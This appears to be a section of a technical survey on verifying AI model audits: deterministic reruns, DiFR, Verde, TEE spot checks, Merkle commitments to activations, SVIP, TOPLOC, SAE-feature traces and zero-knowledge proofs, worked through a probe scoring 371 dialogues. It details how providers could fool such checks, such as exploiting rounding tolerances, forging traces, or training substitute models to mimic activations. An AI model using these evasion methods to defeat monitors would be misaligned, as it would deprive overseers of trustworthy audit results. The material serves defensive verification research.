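The second bug was a misconfiguration on the TPU servers that occasionally made very unlikely tokens look likely, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai in the reply. It lasted from August 25 to September 2. In the same week, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in the compiler that translates programs for TPUs. This bug sometimes caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong ones. Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12.

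Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change.

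The compiler bug would have been difficult to catch with a single rerun. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. But the faulty operation gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which is a reason to do some reruns on a different kind of hardware. The bug acted only after the model's last layer, so a probe would have received accurate activations whether it read a fixed dialogue or Claude's own replies, though in the replies those activations would have been for text that Claude should not have written.

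### Who can rerun, and how close is close enough

Repeating an inspection requires the model's weights, the tool and the full input. If the model generates text during the run, it also requires the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices of token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the seed, and can't see any hidden instructions the company adds to their prompts. An auditor who chose the dialogues is better placed but still lacks the weights. The company can do the rerun itself, which will catch accidents, but a company that faked the first run could also fake the rerun. To guard against this, the company has to trust a third party with the weights or use sealed hardware on its own premises for the rerun.

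Unless both runs use the same deterministic setup, the auditor also has to choose a tolerance. Suppose honest reruns change a probe's score by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tolerance of 0.02 would trigger false alarms on about 17 of the 371 dialogues, and a tolerance of 0.03 on only about one. But the wider tolerance would also let the company report a score of 1.02 as 0.995, below the threshold, without triggering an alarm.

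Averaging the differences between the two runs helps if the company alters every score. If it lowered all 371 by 0.01, most would pass individually, but the average difference would be about 19 times as far from zero as noise alone would normally put it. Averaging does little to expose a single altered score. For dialogues close to the threshold, the auditor would do better to ask for the raw scores and decide how to treat them than to rely on the number of flags.

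Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed this kind of comparison for text that a model generates. The main version, Token-DiFR, relies on the way many engines choose tokens. For each possible token i, the engine computes

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

and picks the token with the highest total. Here ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, and g_i is a random number that the seed determines. A verifier with the same seed gets the same g_i, so only differences in ℓ_i can lead to a different choice.

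The verifier runs the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token's total falls below that of the token the verifier would have chosen. If the verifier's top two totals are 5.10 and 5.08, a provider that chose the second token gets a divergence of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. Choosing a token with a total of 3.60 would give a divergence of 1.50, which is much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme divergences and averages over many tokens. The verifier can process the whole text at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

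To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues measured divergences in honest runs on different GPUs and allowed false alarms 1% of the time. More than 98% of tokens in honest runs matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It usually needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler form of compression, in which the provider stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. A provider using a compressed model could defeat a simpler test, based on the text's average probability, by adjusting the temperature until that average looked right. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model because the individual tokens did not match the seed.

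Variation between honest runs can hide small faults. For one Qwen model, the team pooled honest runs from two generations of GPU, and the method's standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top two candidates. The score detected both when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. Runs of the same model under the Transformers library diverged so much that the team left them out of the honest pool, although nobody had tampered with them. Someone has to decide which differences are acceptable, and a dishonest provider will argue for accepting more of them.

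In an interpretability audit, Token-DiFR can provide evidence that the right model generated the text, but not that a probe read the model's activations. A companion method compares compressed activations, which are closer to what a probe uses, and it needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model.

### Two provers and a referee

When two runs disagree by more than rounding can explain, someone has to work out which one is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two provers and accepts the results if they match. If they differ, a referee finds the first step on which the provers disagree and recomputes only that step.

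For a training job, each prover saves the state of the model at intervals and sends the referee a hash of each saved state. The referee finds the first hash that differs. Both provers then rerun only the stretch just before it, saving more often, and the search repeats until it reaches a single training step. With 20 saved states at each level, a prover reruns less than 6% of the job. The provers then send hashes for every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee again finds the first mismatch. If the provers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output, the referee computes the output to see who is right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

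An inspection run has no training steps, so the referee could go straight to the list of operations. Suppose one prover reports a score of 1.4 and the other −0.7, and the agreed list includes the hook and the probe. If one prover's hook copied the wrong row, the hashes would match through every layer up to the hook and then differ. The referee could settle the dispute by repeating only that copying operation.

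Verde works only if honest provers get bit-for-bit identical results, even on different chips. The team therefore wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in a fixed order. With RepOps, Llama 3.1 8B took 98% longer to run on one type of GPU, and a 1-billion-parameter model took 218% longer on an older, smaller GPU. RepOps works at 32-bit precision on a single GPU, whereas companies usually run large models at lower precision across several. Another approach is to imitate the original chip. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor.

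In Verde, the client gets the right answer as long as at least one prover is honest. If both provers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the referee doesn't check it. Verde is also awkward for closed models, because the company would have to give its weights to a second, independent prover.

### Spot checks on the company's premises

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that leaves the weights where they are and checks the computation in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. It usually can't hold a large model, so AFTUNE checks the computation in pieces.

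It divides the model into blocks of a few layers. During the run, the company saves the activations that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their hashes. Afterwards, the client picks some blocks to check. For each one, the TEE confirms that the saved data match the hashes, recomputes the block from its saved input, and compares the result with its saved output. The client learns only whether the check passed. Since each block's output is also the next block's input, if the company inserts false activations at any point, at least one block would fail if checked.

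Jin and colleagues measured the overhead mainly on fine-tuning, which is further training on a client's own data. Recording the evidence increased the training time of two language models by 11% to 36%, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes.

Rounding causes more trouble when AFTUNE checks ordinary use of a model. In bfloat16, the tolerance must be so wide that the team could alter activations enough to change the model's output and still stay within the tolerance. At 32-bit precision, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the changes were detectable. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision. They add that a provider answering live requests would rarely have time to work out such changes, but a company with two weeks to answer an auditor would have plenty.

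### How many reruns are enough

Rerunning everything doubles the work, so most schemes check a random sample. The arithmetic is the same as for planted positives. If a company falsifies 1% of a very large number of runs, the chance that 300 random reruns catch at least one false result is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The total number of runs hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 reruns work about as well for a million runs as for a hundred thousand. But the auditor needs more reruns when false results are rarer. If 0.1% of results are false, 300 reruns have only a 26% chance of catching one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

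Small audits are harder than these figures suggest. If the company deletes a single flag from the 371 dialogues, an auditor who reruns 300 of them has an 81% chance of including the affected dialogue. Reaching 95% would take 353 reruns, so it makes more sense to rerun all 371.

AFTUNE also has difficulty detecting tampering that affects only a few blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a company altered 10% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B at one training step, checking half of the blocks would catch it 50% of the time. If the blocks were half the size, the same tampering would affect two blocks instead of one, and the chance of catching it would rise to 75%.

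The calculation is correct only if rerunning a false result always exposes it. If the tolerance is wide enough to hide half of the false results, the chance of catching at least one in the first example falls from 95% to 78%. The company must also commit to all its results, for instance by publishing their hashes, before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it can produce those results honestly and make up the rest. Jin and colleagues advise delaying the checks until the whole job is finished, because a company that sees checks during the job may learn which parts the client tends to pick.

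### Faults that both runs share

A rerun can only reveal differences, so it misses any error that both runs share. If both use the version of vLLM that mishandled Gemma 3, both will produce the same wrong activations. The Falcon-H1 models that ignored their input would have passed any number of reruns on the same machine. Determinism does not help because, as Qin and colleagues note, an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

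Using the same chips and software for both runs allows a tight tolerance, as the DiFR results show, but makes a shared fault more likely. A rerun on different equipment can expose such a fault but requires a wider tolerance. If the budget allows both, the matched rerun is better suited to detecting small alterations and the other to finding bugs. Even a small change to the rerun can help expose a bug. For example, running the dialogue alone would not reproduce the mix-up between rows, whereas replaying the same batch would.

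A rerun also can't show whether the company did other runs that it never declared. The company could inspect three versions of the model, report only the one with no flags, and still have its results match the auditor's reruns on every dialogue.

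## Records of internal activations committed in advance

The company could commit to its results before a spot check by combining the hashes of its records into one hash with a Merkle tree and publishing that hash. It could then reveal one record at a time for the auditor to check. If it instead published a single hash of everything it recorded, an auditor who wanted to see only a few activations would have to obtain all of them, possibly millions, before checking any.

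### One hash for many records

Suppose the company wants to commit to four activations, L₁ to L₄, each from a different dialogue. It hashes each one, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁ = H(L₁), h₂ = H(L₂), h₃ = H(L₃), h₄ = H(L₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

H is the hash function, and the four records are the leaves of the tree. The company publishes only the root, which is usually 32 bytes long. Changing any number in L₃ would change h₃, which would change h₃₄ and then the root.

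Later, the auditor asks to see L₃, the activation (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) from the running example. The company sends it along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes L₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the result matches the published root. The other three activations stay private. Larger trees need only slightly more data per opening. The company would send nine hashes with the activation for 371 dialogues, and 20 for a million.

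A successful opening shows that the company has not changed L₃ since it published the root, but not that L₃ was ever a real activation, because a company can also commit to made-up numbers.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a company advertises a large model but serves users a cheaper one. If an auditor asks for activations after users have received their replies, the company can run the large model on only the requests the auditor picked and hand over genuine activations. If the auditor checks one request in a thousand, this costs the company almost nothing.

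If the company has to publish a root with every reply, it must produce the activations before it knows which requests the auditor will pick. To be safe, it would have to run the large model on every request, so it would save little by using the cheaper one.

This deters a company that cheats to save money, but a company that cheats to get a clean inspection report can easily afford to run two models on 371 dialogues.

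### SVIP and TOPLOC

Two earlier schemes return a record of activations with each reply. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one for customers who rent computing power from small providers to run open models. The provider uses a small network to compress the model's last-layer activations for the customer's prompt into about a thousand numbers, and returns these with the reply. The customer uses a second small network to predict a label from the numbers, and a third to compute the correct label from the prompt and a secret. A platform trains the networks so that the two labels are close only if the activations came from the right model.

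The secret is necessary because a provider that could compute the label could search for numbers that produce the right one, without running a model. This worked 99.9% of the time when Sun and colleagues tried it on a version without a secret. Even with a secret, a provider that sees several hundred prompts can train an adapter to make a smaller model's activations pass, so the platform has to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

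In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 4.4% of honest responses and accepted fewer than 3% of responses from smaller models. Combining results from many prompts makes the method much more reliable, but Sun and colleagues say that it has no strict security guarantee. SVIP also covers only the prompt, so a provider could run the right model on the prompt, which is much quicker than generating text, and have a smaller model write the reply.

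*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) also covers the reply. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in a last-layer activation, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier then runs the model on the finished text and compares the values.

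To allow for rounding, the comparison rejects a record only if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. It also limits the smaller differences among values whose exponents match. Honest runs with different GPUs and attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatches, while a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 and a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, though they chose the cutoffs after looking at the errors in these experiments. Given the gap between 28 and 67, this probably matters little for changes of that size, but it matters more for subtle ones such as slight fine-tuning and 8-bit precision, which they warn are harder to detect.

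TOPLOC also fails to detect a provider that has a cheaper model write the reply and then runs the advertised model over the text to produce the record. The activations in the record are genuine even though the advertised model did not choose the words. Token-DiFR, which checks each token against the random seed, is better suited to catching this. Both methods require the verifier to have the model's weights.

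### Committing to SAE features

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) combines a Merkle tree with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The provider first announces which layer it will record, such as layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B. At each token, the provider runs a public SAE (or a similar network called a transcoder) on that layer's activation and keeps the 32 strongest features with their values. Each leaf of the tree contains one token's list and hashes of the input and reply, so the provider can't later present the list as part of another conversation. The provider publishes the root with the reply. The verifier then picks random token positions and asks the provider to reveal the leaves at those positions and prove that they belong to the tree.

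The verifier scores the opened features against a public library of 96 reference prompts. Liu calls these "probes", but they are not classifiers. For each one, the library lists the 32 features that are strongest when the genuine model reads the prompt, the usual value μ of each feature, and the amount σ by which it varies between honest runs. The score is the average, over all the reference features, of

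|f − μ| / σ

where f is the value in the opened record, or zero if the feature is missing. If a feature usually has a value of 4 and varies by 0.1, an opened value of 4.1 adds 1 to the sum and a missing feature adds 40. The verifier rejects the session if the average exceeds a threshold, which is 1.509 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Liu reports 17 substitutes and adaptations in the abstract and 33 in a fuller list in the paper, all of which were rejected. The most interesting are smaller or related models that Liu trained to imitate the genuine model's activations. Liu also measured how much this training worsened the substitutes' predictions of ordinary text, using perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse.

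| Genuine model | Threshold | Substitute's score before training | Score after training | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.509 | 57.4 | 4.19 | 1.55 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 205.6 | 105.9 | 436 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 280.2 | 43.7 | 30 times |

The two Gemma substitutes became useless as language models and still failed by a wide margin. The Qwen3 result is less reassuring, because about $0.32 of computing removed most of the gap and the substitute could still write. Liu also tried a larger adaptation with longer training, which scored 6.42, and an attack with direct access to the scoring formula, which scored 4.99 at best. These attacks may just have been poorly tuned, since an attacker with more capacity and information should be able to do at least as well as a weaker one. Liu instead takes the results as evidence that stronger attackers do no better.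 Liu did not test full retraining of a substitute, or any genuine model with more than 9 billion parameters.

Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest Qwen3 runs, so none of those runs could trigger a false alarm. Liu had based an earlier threshold of 1.13 on the first 64 runs. After Liu added 48 more with new random seeds, 24 of the 112 exceeded it. A fresh set of honest runs would be a better test of the new threshold.

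Computing the features and the tree added 18.5% to the running time when the model handled one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handled 32 at once.

Liu acknowledges that the commitment does not prove that the features were computed on the stated input. A provider can serve replies from a substitute model, commit to features from the genuine one, and still pass the check. In a test on one GPU, this saved only about 3% of the time that honest service takes. Liu also compares the protocol with an "SVIP-style" check that asks for activations after service. All 11 substitutes passed that check and failed Liu's. However, they passed because the setup had the genuine model answer every SVIP-style check, and the real SVIP returns its numbers with the reply rather than afterward.

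Liu calculates that no list of 32 features can score below 44.24 against the whole Qwen3 library, because the library contains 1,472 different features and any such list must miss most of them. Liu offers this limit as evidence that forgery is hard, but it also applies to an honest provider's list, and the honest runs scored 1.509 or less. The tests must therefore have worked differently, probably by running the model on each reference prompt and comparing the result with that prompt's own values. If so, a forger could copy those values from the public library. It is also unclear how the method would score an ordinary conversation, such as one of the 371 dialogues.

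### Opening random paths through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the model's arithmetic directly, without a library of expected values. When training ends, the company publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Each time it runs the model, it also commits to the trace, which is every number the model computed from input to output.

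Most numbers in a trace are weighted sums of numbers in the layer before, passed through a simple function:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

Here a_j is the number being checked, the a_i are the numbers that feed into it, the w_ij are the model's weights, and φ is the function. Suppose φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the inputs are 2 and 3, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The result should be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so the check fails if the company committed to 0.9.

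The verifier starts by picking a number in the output layer at random. The company opens that number, all the numbers that feed into it, and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks the sum. The verifier then picks one of the incoming numbers at random and repeats the check one layer earlier, until it reaches the original input. To justify the false 0.9, the company could change the 2 to a 3, but then it would have to justify the 3 using numbers from the layer before, and so on back to an input that the verifier already knows.

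Checking individual activation values at random would be simpler but less effective. The team found that differences between models tend to appear in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass even if the output was wrong.

Anchuri and colleagues prove that the method catches a substitute if models with different outputs also have clearly different traces and random paths reveal the difference. They have not proved that real networks meet these conditions, so they tested some. They compared an image classifier trained on cats and dogs with one trained on dogs and squirrels, using 176,100 random paths on pictures of dogs. For each path, they averaged the differences between what the committed model should have computed and what the substitute's activations gave. The smallest average was 0.070, and a perfect match would give zero. They also compared the chat version of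 Llama-2-7B with its base model, whose weights differ from the chat version's by about 5%. The average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

They then tried to forge traces. One attack on Llama-2-7B used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to search for activations that fit a chosen output. The average difference never fell below 0.373 in about 3.5 million path checks. Another attack, which swapped the model's most and least likely next tokens and then adjusted the early activations to match, came much closer, with an average difference of 0.031.

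The protection these gaps provide depends on the tolerance. The protocol as written requires exact equality, but honest runs on different machines rarely match exactly. In an attack on a small three-layer network, 73.3% of forgeries passed at every layer with a tolerance of 0.1, and none did with 0.001. Anchuri and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit rounding errors in models that run at low precision.

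An attacker can also change a single number in the trace and compute everything after it correctly, so that only the altered number fails its check. A random path through a layer of N numbers has a 1 in N chance of reaching that number. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-2-7B's main activations, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. The team considers security against arbitrary cheating on language models an open problem.

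The method's main advantage is speed. Committing to the whole trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof of the same computation took 388 seconds. The evidence for one path is a manageable 3.4 megabytes or so, but it contains weights and activations in readable form, so a company with a secret model would reveal a little more of it with every check.

### What an inspection record would have to contain

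All four schemes address whether a particular model processed a particular text. An auditor also needs to know whether the probe read the right activations from that model, and whether the company reported the scores the probe produced. A company could pass every check described so far without running the probe. It could also commit to genuine activations from the model under audit but report scores from a better-behaved model.

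The schemes would also miss accidents. When the hook in the running example copied an activation from someone else's conversation, the model was working correctly, so its TOPLOC record would have matched. SVIP and TOPLOC record only the last layer, whereas a probe may read a middle layer. Liu's record is more relevant because it contains SAE features, which an auditor might want to inspect. But it keeps only 32 features per token, and the SAE for Gemma-2-9B has 114 active on average, so the record would omit a feature associated with deception if it ranked fortieth.

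To cover the inspection, the company would have to commit to more. Before it sees the dialogues, it should fix the model's weights and the settings of the probe. After the run, it should publish the root of a tree with one leaf for each dialogue, containing the text's hash, the activation that the probe read, the score and the decision. Each item closes a different gap:

| Item in the commitment | What the company could do without it |
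|---|---|
| Probe weights and bias | Use a probe that gives every dialogue a low score |
| Layer and token position | Read activations from a place where the probe doesn't work |
| Threshold | Raise it after seeing the scores |
| Hash of the dialogue | Reuse the activation of a harmless dialogue |
| Activation | Report a score that nobody can recompute |
| Score and decision | Change the result after the run |

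Suppose the auditor opens the leaf for the dialogue that should have been flagged. If it contains the activation (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), the auditor can apply the committed probe, get 1.4, and confirm that the score and decision in the leaf are correct. For a real activation, this takes a few thousand multiplications and doesn't require the model. The activations also need little storage. One from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 kilobytes, so the company would need about 3 megabytes to keep one for each of the 371 dialogues.

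If the hook had copied the wrong row, the leaf would contain (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and a score of −0.7, which would also pass this check. The auditor still has to establish that the activation came from the stated dialogue, for example by rerunning the model on that dialogue up to the layer the probe reads and comparing every number in the resulting activation with the one in the leaf.

The random-path method could also be extended to do this. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, like most of the numbers in a trace, so a path could start at the score and lead back through the model to the dialogue. This would work well for catching the wrong-row error, because the whole activation would be inconsistent with the text, but it would be much worse at catching a small, deliberate change. In the three-number example, changing the last entry from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.8, so the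 dialogue is no longer flagged. A real activation has thousands of entries, and if a company altered only a few of them, a single random path would usually miss the change.

None of the four papers tests a record that includes the probe. Even with such a record, an auditor would need either the model's weights to rerun the computation or a company willing to reveal some of those weights along each path. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the company could instead prove that the numbers on a path satisfy the equations without revealing the numbers, but they have not built this.

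## Cryptographic proofs that a computation was done

Other researchers have built proofs that cover a model's whole computation without revealing its weights or activations. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that anyone can check. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, but checking it takes much less than repeating the run.

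### Checking a product without computing it

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check a product that someone else has computed.

To check the claim that AB = C for n × n matrices, a verifier can pick a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. If the claim is true, the two always match. Computing both takes only about 3n² steps, because it requires three multiplications of a matrix by a vector and avoids multiplying two matrices.

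Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but someone claims that the last entry is 13. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

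If C has a wrong entry in row i and column j, switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i. At most one of the two settings can make that gap zero, so a single trial misses the error with probability at most one half. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability less than one in a million. For n = 4,096, the twenty trials take about 1 billion steps, while computing the product takes 69 billion multiplications.

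The other party has to fix C before seeing r. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C.

Proof systems draw the entries of r from a much larger set than 0 and 1. With a billion possible values for each entry, a single trial has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an error.

### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' test requires the checker to have all three tables, and one of them may contain the company's secret weights. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. To build one, the company first has to turn the network into equations between whole numbers.

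The probe from the running example shows how this works. Multiplying its weights and the activation by 10 gives w = (10, −5, 20) and h = (8, −12, 5). The bias becomes −100, and the score is

(10)(8) + (−5)(−12) + (20)(5) − 100 = 140

which stands for 1.4. The threshold becomes 100. To prove that the probe flagged the dialogue, the company shows that 140 − 101 = 39 appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 up to some limit. To prove that the dialogue passed, it would have to show that 100 − 140 = −40 appears there, which it can't.

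The table needs a limit because the arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, so −40 is the same as a positive number just below 2.1 billion. Without a limit, −40 would pass as positive, and the company could "prove" that the flagged dialogue was clean. A dishonest company could exploit any equation that holds only because of the wraparound, so *Sable* bounds every quantity to prevent this. Similar tables handle operations other than sums and products, such as the exponentials in attention.

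The company then commits to the weights and all the intermediate numbers, and must answer random challenges about them. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to check a matrix product. The method treats each table as the values of a polynomial at certain points. Polynomials from two different tables disagree almost everywhere, so comparing the claimed and correct products at one random point is enough. The correct value at that point is a sum, with 4,096 terms if the tables are 4,096 wide. In each round of a procedure called sumcheck, the company sends a short polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. After 12 rounds, the verifier needs only one value of the polynomial for each of the two tables being multiplied, and the company proves that these values match its commitments.

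The company can compute each challenge itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the two parties don't have to exchange messages live. The hashing also prevents the company from adjusting its numbers to suit a challenge. Adding random masks keeps the revealed values from giving away anything about the weights. A proof of this kind that is also short and quick to check is called a zkSNARK.

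### What a proof about a probe has to cover

In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications. A company could prove those quickly, but the proof would show only that it knows some list of numbers that gives the reported score. In the three-number example, the list (0, 0, 0) gives a score of −1, so even a company without a model could use it to produce a valid proof of a clean score for any dialogue.

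A useful proof has to start from the dialogue and cover every layer used to compute the activation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, or about 4 trillion for a dialogue of 500 tokens. If the probe reads the middle layer, the proof can leave out the second half of the model, but it must still cover the earlier tokens because attention uses them.

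Some designs make it easy to prove the model's computation only up to the layer the probe reads. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer, with a chain of hashes linking the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Once the model has run, different machines can produce the proofs in any order. An auditor checking a probe that reads layer 14 would need only the proofs up to that layer, plus one for the probe.

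### Proofs of evaluations and explanations

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes using proofs to support published test results. The developer produces one proof for each test question. Each proof includes a hash of the model's weights, so a reader can check that the same model answered every question. South, Camuto and colleagues tested this on small models, including image classifiers and the language model nanoGPT, which needs a separate proof for every token it generates.

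A bundle of these proofs also reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. South and colleagues therefore suggest a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final accuracy. In the running example, a company could use the same method to prove how many of the 371 dialogues its probe flagged, without revealing any scores.

They also suggest that a company could answer users immediately and produce the proofs later, or only when someone challenges an answer. A challenge helps connect an evaluation to the model in use, because the company fails the challenge if it cannot produce a proof with the same hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies a related idea to larger language models. The developer commits to a version of the model, and an auditor then chooses the evaluation.

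*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to proving that an inspection was done. Its example is a bank that refuses someone a loan and has to explain why. The bank could give a false explanation, or explain a different model from the one that made the decision. The explanation method is LIME, which makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The largest weights in the formula indicate which facts about the applicant mattered most.

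In ExpProof, the bank commits to its model in advance and proves both the decision and the explanation. Two details of the design would be useful for other inspection tools. The bank could make a discriminatory decision look harmless by choosing which changes to try, so the changes depend on two random numbers, one that the bank committed to earlier and one that the customer supplies. ExpProof also checks that the formula's error is close to a limit that no formula can beat, which takes much less work than repeating the search for the best formula inside the proof.

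Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on random forests and small neural networks, using three standard datasets and a server with 64 processors. For neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. These models are tiny compared with language models. LIME also looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, so ExpProof does not show that a tool read the model's activations correctly.

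### The cost of proving 371 probe scores

Liao and colleagues provide a good basis for estimating the resources needed to prove that a probe on a language model ran correctly. They prove the output of reward models, which developers use in training to score how good a response is. The last step of a reward model multiplies the final token's activation by a list of weights to get one number, just as a linear probe does.

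For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 512 tokens, the full process took an average of 206 seconds on a machine with one A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Linking the computation to the committed weights took about 155 of those seconds. Checking a proof for this model took 4 to 5 seconds.

If each of the 371 dialogues had 512 tokens, proving all their scores would take about 21 hours on one A100, or perhaps half that if the probe read the middle layer. The auditor could check the proofs in about half an hour. That is practical for an audit, but proving the scores of a monitor that reads a million such dialogues a day would need about 2,400 A100s running continuously.

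These figures leave out some of the work an auditor would want proved. The proofs by Liao and colleagues begin after the software has split the text into tokens and turned them into numbers, so the company could feed in the numbers for a harmless dialogue and still produce a valid proof. A proof for an audit would also have to cover those first steps, which add little computation.

The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and its scores differ somewhat from the original's. At 512 tokens, the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model agreed on which of two responses was better in 192 of 200 comparisons. Their scores differed by an average of 0.94 at 512 tokens and 2.33 at 1,024 tokens. If a probe's scores shifted similarly, it could misclassify dialogues near its threshold.

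### Larger language models

Proofs for language models have become much faster. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of zkGPT, a 2025 system for models about the size of GPT-2. On a machine with 192 processor cores, proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as running the model. Two systems released in November 2026 reduce that ratio below 100.

FlashProve is a provable inference prototype that Anthropic developed with outside cryptographers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to confirm that a middleman or attacker has not substituted another model. It could also help verify compliance with future rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

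The other is Sable, Solberg's own system, which takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If each of the 371 dialogues had 4,096 tokens, running Sable on all of them would take about nine and a half hours and cost $24, not including the probe.

| System | Model | Length proved | Hardware | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
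|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | One inference | One A100 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| VRMaaS (2026) | 8B reward model | 512 tokens | One A100 | 206 seconds | Only partly from auditors |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 tokens | One H100 | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | Yes |

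The hardware and models differ too much for the times to serve as a ranking. Maverick, for instance, uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

The two newest systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers one token by default, the most likely one after a stretch of text, and doesn't check random choices of token. That would be a minor limitation for a probe on a fixed dialogue, because computing the next token involves every layer and all the earlier text. A Sable proof covers a complete reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

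Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights of a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. It is also meant for auditors who can handle a proof of about 135 megabytes. Checking a proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 19 seconds on a single processor core.

### Integer models and the models companies serve

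All the systems in the table prove computations by a whole-number version of the model, but companies serve models in low-precision floating-point formats such as bfloat16. Song considers this a more fundamental problem than the amount of computing the proofs require, because a proof about the whole-number version doesn't cover the computation that produced the reply.

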